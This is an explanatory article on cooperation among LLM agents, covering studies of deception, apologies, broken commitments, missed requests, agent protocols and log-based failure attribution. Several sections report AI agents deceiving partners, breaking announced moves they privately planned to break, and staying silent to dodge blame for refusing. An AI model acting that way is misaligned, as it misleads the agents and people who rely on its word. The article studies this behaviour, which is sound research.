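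In the two-player game, deception still didn't benefit agents in the long run, because partners stopped cooperating with agents that lied. The researchers simulated a population in which personas with higher payoffs became more common, and repeated the simulation with payoffs resampled from their games. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents was stable in 26 percent of the samples. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70 percent.

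### When punishment hits everyone

Messages had the opposite effect in a game where agents could not punish only the deceiver. Four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, each agent could either harvest apples for itself or clean up waste for no reward. Unless at least two agents cleaned, waste built up and eventually reduced the harvest. The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent was deceptive.

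| The other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned in 71 to 78 percent of rounds when messages were possible, compared with about 62 percent when they were not. This raised the group's total payoff, but the deceptive agent's payoff rose by more than the group's did, so the others together earned less.

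Tirapongprasert and colleagues partly attribute this to "the anonymity of blame" in a public channel. But every agent could see a labelled record of who had harvested and who had cleaned, which was enough evidence to blame the deceiver. The others had no way to act on it, because they would all lose apples if they stopped cleaning. In the helping game, by contrast, A can refuse B and still help C.

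Even when agents can choose whom to punish, communication can leave them worse off. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, one-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128. The researchers attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised both contributions and payoffs. But if four players share the fund equally, that multiplier returns each player's contribution in full, so players gain nothing by holding back.

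### Apologies from current models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four much more capable models in *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone and let each decide whether to apologise. They then showed both copies the two decisions and asked for their next moves. There was no noise, and each agent knew that the other had chosen its action, so a victim had to decide whether to forgive a deliberate defection.

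The table shows how often agents cooperated after the offender apologised. Where both had defected, the offender is the first of the two agents.

| Model | Offender, after exploiting its partner | Victim | Offender, after mutual defection | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
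| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always escaped from mutual defection, whereas Gemma's neutral agents returned to cooperation only 22 percent of the time. The experiments can't be compared exactly, since this one lasted only one more round, but they show that GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 is not typical of language models. Results also vary between models from the same company. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model whose partner had exploited it went back to cooperating only 3.4 percent of the time, and 1.7 percent when the game was likely to end sooner.

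Depending on the model, an apology can predict more cooperation or less. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it had not. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49 percent of the time if it had apologised and 94 percent if it had not. An agent that treats every apology as a sign of future cooperation would therefore trust Mistral too much when it apologises after mutual defection.

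An apology should be more convincing when the agent gives something up to make it, because an agent that plans to defect again has less to gain from doing so. In a second experiment, agents that apologised could take over some of their partner's penalty points. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 took points in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Claude took points in 14 trials, and mutual cooperation followed in 3 of them, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it apologised without taking any. Mistral took points in all 30 trials, and its partner cooperated in one. The agents chose whether to take points, so these comparisons don't show what effect taking them had. The transfers also didn't change any later payoff, so the experiment is a weak test of whether giving something up makes an apology more convincing.

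Repair through action worked in a small test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). An agent competed with one rival over how much to produce. When the researchers made the rival overproduce, the agent raised its own output to 5 units, slightly more than its most profitable response. When they made the rival cut back sharply, the agent lowered its output to 3.75 units, the best level for the two together, although it could have earned more that round by producing 6.25.

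Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents that they could deceive, but models also break their word without such instructions. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents in groups of five wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose their actual move. Across six games, the share of announcements that models broke ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 62 percent in another. Where models broke announcements most often, their private plans usually showed that they had intended to do so from the start.

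An agent can break its announcement without exploiting anyone. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama-4-Maverick agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. But when Shi and colleagues had different models play together, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not. This created payoff gaps that began in the first round and lasted for all ten. A's experience with one model's promises is therefore a poor guide to another model's promises, or even to the same model's promises in a different task.

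### Which results survive a change of prompt

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much such results depend on how the prompt is written. They told pairs of agents to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma strategically and maximise their own payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when this persona was written as a plain paragraph, and 23 percent when it was written as a descriptive list.

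The researchers also varied how they described the game and how they presented its history. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
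| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9* | 9 |
| Format of the history | 6 | 3* | 14* | 1* |

Changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played another language model, but by only 27 points on average against programs with fixed strategies. The effect was also larger against another language model for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Retaliation could explain the larger effects, since a prompt that makes both agents slightly more suspicious gives each of them more defections to retaliate against.

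Cooperation can also depend on details that don't affect which move is best. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that cooperation changed when they multiplied every payoff by the same number or switched the prompts between English and Vietnamese.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye et al., 2026) argues that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. By that standard, the rates of 9 and 22 percent are not enough to predict how other agents will behave or to rank models by how forgiving they are. The benefit of messages is better supported, because the experimenters compared the same personas with and without them. But they tested it on one model with one set of prompts, and they told the agents in the silent condition that they could not communicate, which may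 itself have made those agents more suspicious.

A more varied test also found that errors favour aggressive strategies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt, and then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Reversing 10 percent of actions made aggressive strategies more likely to take over in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the simplest prompt, their share of wins rose from 2 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14 to 31 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The argument about excuses follows from Bayes' rule, so it doesn't depend on prompts, which affect only how often guilty and innocent agents make the same excuse.

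### From flipped actions to missed requests

In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment, both agents saw the same history, including the moves that noise had reversed. If noise turned an agent's cooperation into defection, the agent knew that its partner had seen a defection and could respond to that. When B misses a request, it doesn't know that its partner has seen it fail to help.

Like B, though, the agents in the experiment could not tell their own accidents from their decisions. The prompts listed every move as one the agent "chose" and did not mark the ones that noise had reversed. Any claim that a particular defection was an accident would have been a guess. This is another reason to think that messages helped mainly by coordinating the next move.

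That benefit should carry over to missed requests. If A and B are each withholding help because of what the other seems to have done, they can agree to start again without deciding who was at fault. The benefit may be even greater for A and B, because missed requests, unlike the noise in the experiment, never restore cooperation by accident.

The use of excuses should carry over less well to missed requests. An agent that fails by ordinary accident can explain itself first, but B does not know it missed a request until A brings it up. B can then reply that it never saw the request, but an agent that read the request and ignored it could say the same. The experiment also delivered every message, whereas a channel that loses requests may lose explanations too.

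Two other experiments from 2026 do vary whether requests get through. In one, Zhou and colleagues studied disrupted messages. Among failed runs with complete records, 21 percent showed no immediate sign of a problem, and this rose to 76 percent when part of a message was missing. In such cases, an agent might not know that there was a failure to blame anyone for. But the study measured whether teams completed their tasks, and the agents had no selfish reason to refuse requests.

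*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that arrive but go unread. Simulated agents could read only a limited number of messages before requests expired. When junk traffic was heavy, agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every request. When agents first read messages whose senders had paid a refundable deposit, requesters found about 60 percent of the agents they needed, in groups of 1,000 to 16,000. The probability s that a request is seen can therefore depend on the recipient's reading rule as much as on the network. The study measured how well agents found each other and did not test whether they blamed those that stayed silent.

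Neither experiment combines missed requests with a repeated choice between helping and refusing. Researchers could combine them by adapting Tirapongprasert and colleagues' game. They would hide one request in ten from its recipient and leave it out of that agent's history, instead of reversing one action in ten. They could then compare how often agents retaliate under each kind of error, and test whether messages still help when the agent that stayed silent doesn't know it has anything to explain.

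## Acknowledgements, retries and logs

B can remove most of A's doubt with a short message confirming that the request arrived. If A receives this acknowledgement from B's program but no help follows, A can rule out a missed request and conclude that B either refused or tried to help and failed. But the acknowledgement travels over the same unreliable channel as the request, so if A doesn't get one, either message may have been lost.

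### One request, with 10 percent loss each way

Suppose the channel loses 10 percent of messages in each direction, independently, and B's program acknowledges every request it receives. A then gets an acknowledgement 81 percent of the time. The request is lost in 10 percent of cases, and the acknowledgement is lost in another 9 percent. So when A gets no acknowledgement, there is still a 47 percent chance that B's program received the request.

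A can also see whether anyone has repaired the job. As before, an ordinary agent refuses 2 percent of the requests it sees. Without acknowledgements, A put the chance that a silence was a refusal at 15 percent. With them, if we ignore failed attempts, an acknowledged request that brings no help must have been refused. If A gets neither an acknowledgement nor help, the chance of a refusal is only 0.0018/0.1018, or 1.8 percent, because an ordinary agent that had seen the request would almost always have done the repair.

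A's opinion of B's character changes in the same way. If constant refusers' programs also acknowledge the requests they receive, the chance that B is a constant refuser rises from 10 to 85 percent when B's program acknowledges a request but B doesn't answer. It rises only to 17 percent when A receives neither an acknowledgement nor an answer. When the system had no acknowledgements, it rose to 48.5 percent after any silence.

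If A asks a question instead of requesting a repair, B's answer can go missing too. Without acknowledgements, A would get no answer 21 percent of the time. The request went missing in 48 percent of those cases, B refused in 9 percent, and B's answer went missing in the other 43 percent. In that last group, A would be wrong to blame B, which had already answered.

Now let A send the request once more if no acknowledgement arrives.

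| | No retry | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| B gets the request | 90% | 99% |
| A gets an acknowledgement | 81% | 96% |
| B has the request, if A gets no acknowledgement | 47% | 72% |
| B refused, if A gets neither an acknowledgement nor help | 1.8% | 5% |

A has to resend only 19 percent of requests, and this raises s, the probability that a request is seen, from 0.9 to 0.99. Two agents using generous tit for tat then need to forgive far fewer silences.

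### When a retry is worth its cost

Suppose the deadline has passed with no acknowledgement or help, and A will withhold help from B if it doesn't retry. Allowing for the 10 percent of agents that always refuse, a second request has about a 72 percent chance of reaching a willing agent that missed the first one and getting its help. If W is the loss from wrongly punishing a willing partner, a retry is worthwhile whenever the loss from sending it is less than 0.72W.

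If B would respond to punishment by withholding help once, W is 1.7, so A should retry unless a retry would lower its payoff by more than 1.22. Even doing the repair lowers B's payoff by only 1, and sending a message should take far less effort. If punishment would make A lose ten rounds of cooperation, W is 18 and the limit rises to about 13. These figures leave out the value of the help itself, which is another 3 for A.

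The calculation doesn't apply during an outage, when A should wait before retrying or use another route.

A retry can also make B do a job twice, because B already has the request 47% of the time when no acknowledgement arrives. This does little harm if the job is a test, but may do a lot if it is a payment. Both copies of the request should carry the same identifier so that B can recognise the second as a duplicate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which defines a widely supported standard for communication between agents, gives every message an identifier but lets agents choose whether to use it to detect duplicates. Before repeating a request that is unsafe to carry out twice, A should find out whether B checks for duplicates.

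### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

When B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B has the request. B doesn't know that A knows this, because the acknowledgement might have gone missing. A could confirm the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that confirmation arrived.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed this limit using the coordinated attack problem. Two generals win if they attack together and lose badly if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The generals want a plan that sometimes leads to an attack but never lets one of them attack alone.

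No such plan exists. If one did, some attack would need the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last of those messages can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive, or the first would attack alone. The attack therefore didn't need the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it did. The only exception is a plan in which the generals attack without exchanging any messages.

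To blame B, A only needs to know that B saw the request. It doesn't need common knowledge, which matters when both agents have to change what they do at the same time.

Ariel Rubinstein's email game, published in 1989, shows that a lack of common knowledge can stop agents from coordinating even if they accept some risk. In one version, agents A and B share a database that is faulty one day in ten, and only A can detect the fault. If both switch to a backup on a faulty day, each gains 2. An agent that switches alone, or when nothing is wrong, loses 3. When there is a fault, A's program automatically alerts B's, B's program confirms the alert, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which has a 10 percent chance of happening to each message.

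1. If B gets no alert, there is a 99 percent chance that the database is fine, so B doesn't switch.
2. If A gets no confirmation of its alert, there is a 53 percent chance that B never received the alert and won't switch. Even if B would switch in every other case, switching would lose A an average of 0.63. A doesn't switch.
3. If B gets the alert but hears nothing after confirming it, there is a 53 percent chance that its confirmation went missing. A would then be in the position described in step 2 and wouldn't switch, so B doesn't switch either.

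The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Even after fifty confirmations, neither agent switches, although both know about the fault and each knows that the other knows.

### When high confidence is enough

The agents in this example can coordinate if they stop confirming. Suppose A sends one alert and always switches when there is a fault, and B switches whenever it gets an alert. A then expects to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and B knows when it gets the alert that A is switching. Neither can do better by changing its plan. If A sends three copies of the alert, the chance that B misses all of them is one in a thousand, and A's expected gain rises to 1.995.

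Confirmations did harm because whenever one failed to arrive, A became less confident that B would switch. A should switch if it is more than 60 percent sure that B will. It is 90 percent sure without confirmations, but only 47 percent sure if it expects one and doesn't get it.

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave a general definition of this weaker condition. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. In the version without confirmations, an alert that arrives produces common 0.9-belief, which is enough here. De Freitas and colleagues also use "common knowledge" to include credible beliefs of this kind.

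Two agents trying to end a quarrel need much less confidence. If A helps first and B doesn't respond, A loses 1. If B does respond, they might gain ten rounds of cooperation, worth 18 to A. A should therefore help first if it thinks B is at least about 5 percent likely to respond. The coordinated attack problem is a serious obstacle only when an agent acting alone would lose a lot compared with what both stand to gain.

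### What people take to be public

People coordinate without exchanging endless confirmations. De Freitas and colleagues tested how people judge what others know. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, both saw a car crash while talking in their garden. In another, only Edward saw the crash, and Sally's roommate told her about it and said that Edward had seen it.

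Participants rated how sure Edward was that the crash had happened, and how sure he was of longer and longer statements about what he and Sally knew about each other's knowledge. When the two had watched together, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for the crash itself, 76 for a statement with two levels of knowledge about knowledge, and 73 for one with six. Ratings for these statements were much lower when only Sally knew that the other had seen the crash.

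The researchers then tried a statement with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with: one who thought the pattern held however long the statement became, one who thought it didn't, or one who thought there was no way to know. Sixty-three percent agreed with the first when the characters had watched together. When only Sally knew about the other character's knowledge, 23 percent still agreed with the first, although nothing in that story justified it.

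The second study used cartoons of two security guards who saw someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in plain view of each other, 90 percent of the 57 participants accepted the 18-level statement. When each was hidden from the other, 18 percent still accepted it. Average ratings in the hidden case for shorter statements about the guards' knowledge of each other were between 30 and 36, when they should have been near zero. Some of this may come from people avoiding the ends of the scale, but the pattern of answers suggests that people also treat private or limited knowledge as common knowledge.

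A person who supervises software agents could wrongly assume that agents sharing a message channel know what the others have read. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents who watch vandalism in a courtyard through cracks in their curtains. They all see the same thing, but none of them knows that the others do. Agents are in the same position if they can read a channel but can't see who else has read it, even if the channel looks public to the person who set it up.

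### How protocols separate received, refused and failed

Designers of agent protocols have dealt with some of this ambiguity by defining separate replies to a request. In the request protocol published by FIPA (2002), a standards body for software agents, an agent that decides against a request must send a refusal. If it accepts, it must later report success or failure. It may send an agreement first, but it can skip this step if, for example, it can finish the job before the request's reply deadline. At any point, an agent can reply that it did not understand a message.

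Under these rules, B must not refuse by staying silent. If the deadline passes without a reply, then B missed the request, B's reply got lost, B crashed, or B broke the protocol. The protocol has no separate message to confirm receipt, and it explicitly leaves designers to handle unexpected endings.

Google released A2A, a much newer protocol, in April 2025, and its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). When an agent accepts a message as a task, it gives the task an identifier and a state that the sender can look up. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines these states, and the table compares them with the replies in the older protocol.

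| What happened | FIPA reply | A2A task state |
|---|---|---|
| B's system received the request | None | Submitted |
| B accepted it or started work | Agree (sometimes optional) | Working |
| B turned it down | Refuse | Rejected |
| B tried and failed | Failure | Failed |
| B finished | Inform-done or inform-result | Completed |
| B needs more information | None | Input required |

Even with the A2A states, A may not know why B rejected a task. B may have been unable to do it or unwilling, and these deserve different amounts of blame. B can attach a message with its reason, but A has to decide whether to believe it.

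The default settings can also hide the acknowledgement. Unless A asks for an immediate response, its call doesn't return until B has finished, failed, rejected the task or stopped to ask for something. Ghumare warns that this default is a likely cause of timeouts. A timeout after B has worked for twenty minutes looks the same to A as a missed request. If A asks for an immediate response, it gets the task's identifier at the start and can check on progress later.

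If even that first response goes missing, A can ask B's server for a list of the tasks A is allowed to see. If the task is listed, the request arrived and only the response was lost. If it isn't, the request may still have arrived, since agents can answer simple requests with a direct message instead of creating a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also warns that a task's history may leave out some messages and that agents must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

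### Why an agent might avoid acknowledging

So far B has acknowledged every request it received. But if A blames B only for requests that B acknowledged, an agent that intends to refuse can avoid blame by not acknowledging the request. If all such agents do this, A learns no more from receiving neither an acknowledgement nor a reply than it learned from receiving no reply before it introduced acknowledgements.

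One remedy is to have the receiving server acknowledge the request before B decides anything, so that B can't hide that the request was delivered. B can still claim not to have read it, and A can answer that claim only by giving B a duty to check its messages.

A can also set the penalty for unexplained silence after the deadline, U, slightly higher than the penalty for an open refusal, R. If B refuses openly, its reply has a 10 percent chance of going missing, so B loses 0.9R + 0.1U on average. If B stays silent, it loses U. B therefore does better to refuse openly than to stay silent whenever R is less than U. With R = 1 and U = 1.1, B loses 1.01 on average by refusing openly, 1.1 by staying silent and 1 by helping, so it does best to help.

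This rule makes B responsible by default for requests that go missing. If A sends each request only once, a willing agent loses 0.11 per request on average, but if A retries once, the average loss falls to about 0.01. A can therefore reasonably treat a missed deadline as B's responsibility only after making a proper effort to reach B.

The opposite default leaves A responsible for the job until B accepts it. If B hasn't accepted by the deadline, A does the repair itself or passes it to a named backup, without blaming B. The job gets done and innocent agents are protected from blame, but B can avoid work by never accepting any. This default suits agents that share a goal. If agents have a selfish reason to refuse, A also needs a way to penalize silence.

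### Finding the agent at fault from a log

After a task fails, an investigator can work backwards from the log. When a program does this, researchers call it automated failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as using a transcript of everything the agents produced to find the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. Step accuracy is how often the program finds that step. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, which is easier because an agent usually takes several steps.

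The best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 transcripts of failed runs, each labelled with the decisive error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that two agent systems running on GPT-4o produced the transcripts. Who&When's creators tried three simple methods, in which a language model read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even leading models did very badly at finding the step with the decisive error.

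Newer methods do better at this, but it remains hard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from one step to the next, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares. Every method still found the right agent much more often than the right step. The paper gives these results for a simple version in which a language model screened the transcripts directly:

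| Part of Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted systems | 53% | 19% |
| Algorithm-generated systems | 42% | 29% |

If A's logs were equally hard to interpret, this version would blame the wrong agent about half the time. Before withholding help, A needed to be at least 63 percent sure that B always refused help, and a single decisive error would leave A much less sure than that.

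*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also describes AgentRx, a method that gives the judge less to work out. A language model writes rules that a correct run should follow, then checks every step against them and passes the results to the judge. One rule could be that an agent must accept or refuse a request before the deadline. AgentRx could then find unanswered requests without guessing anyone's motives.

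The task definition doesn't account for lost requests. The program has to blame a step that some agent took, but if the channel loses A's request to B, no agent has made an error. B took no step, so the program may blame A's request or whatever A did next.

A newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. If B refuses at midnight but A could still do the repair before morning, failure becomes inevitable only when A lets its last chance pass. The definition therefore assigns the failure to A, even though B refused deliberately. It identifies the last agent that could have saved the job, which is useful for repairing a system but a poor basis for punishment.

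It would help to know how often agents ignore or withhold information rather than never receive it. MAST, Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 categories of failure, is based on more than 1,600 transcripts and has separate categories for agents that withhold information and agents that ignore what another agent told them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites MAST for the finding that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors, but gives no rates for these two categories. Agents failed to pass information on clearly in about 6 percent of the 456 communication failures described earlier, but that figure can't be used as a refusal rate because it includes poor communication as well as deliberate withholding.

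### What a log has to record

To separate a refusal from a missed request, a log needs to follow the request through several stages.

| Stage | Evidence in the log | If nothing further happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The request's identifier and the time A sent it | The request probably went missing |
| Delivered | B's server recorded the same identifier | B didn't read it, and is at fault only if it should have |
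| Read | The request appears in the full input to B's model | B overlooked it, misunderstood it or refused |
| Understood | B described the job correctly in its own words | B refused or failed to act |
| Accepted | B agreed to do the job | B tried and failed, or broke its word |

Many logs leave out the evidence for the third stage. A transcript that contains only what agents produced can't show whether B's model received the request. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* records the input and output of every step and which agent was acting. An investigator can then check whether the request was in B's prompt or whether, for example, the software had removed it to save space.

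To check that B understood a request, A can ask B to say which job it will do and by when, instead of accepting an automatic "received". B's answer is better evidence, though no log can prove that a model understood a request. If B names the wrong job, A can correct the misunderstanding early. If B names the right job, it may still not do it, but it will find it hard to claim later that it never saw the request.

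Who keeps the log also matters. If A and B belong to different companies, each can alter its own records, and A could claim to have sent a request that it never sent. A receipt digitally signed by B that identifies the exact request would prove that the request arrived, but B can avoid signing for the same reason it can avoid acknowledging. A server that neither agent controls can record deliveries without B's cooperation. If both agents can read its records, they at least have the same evidence about which requests arrived.
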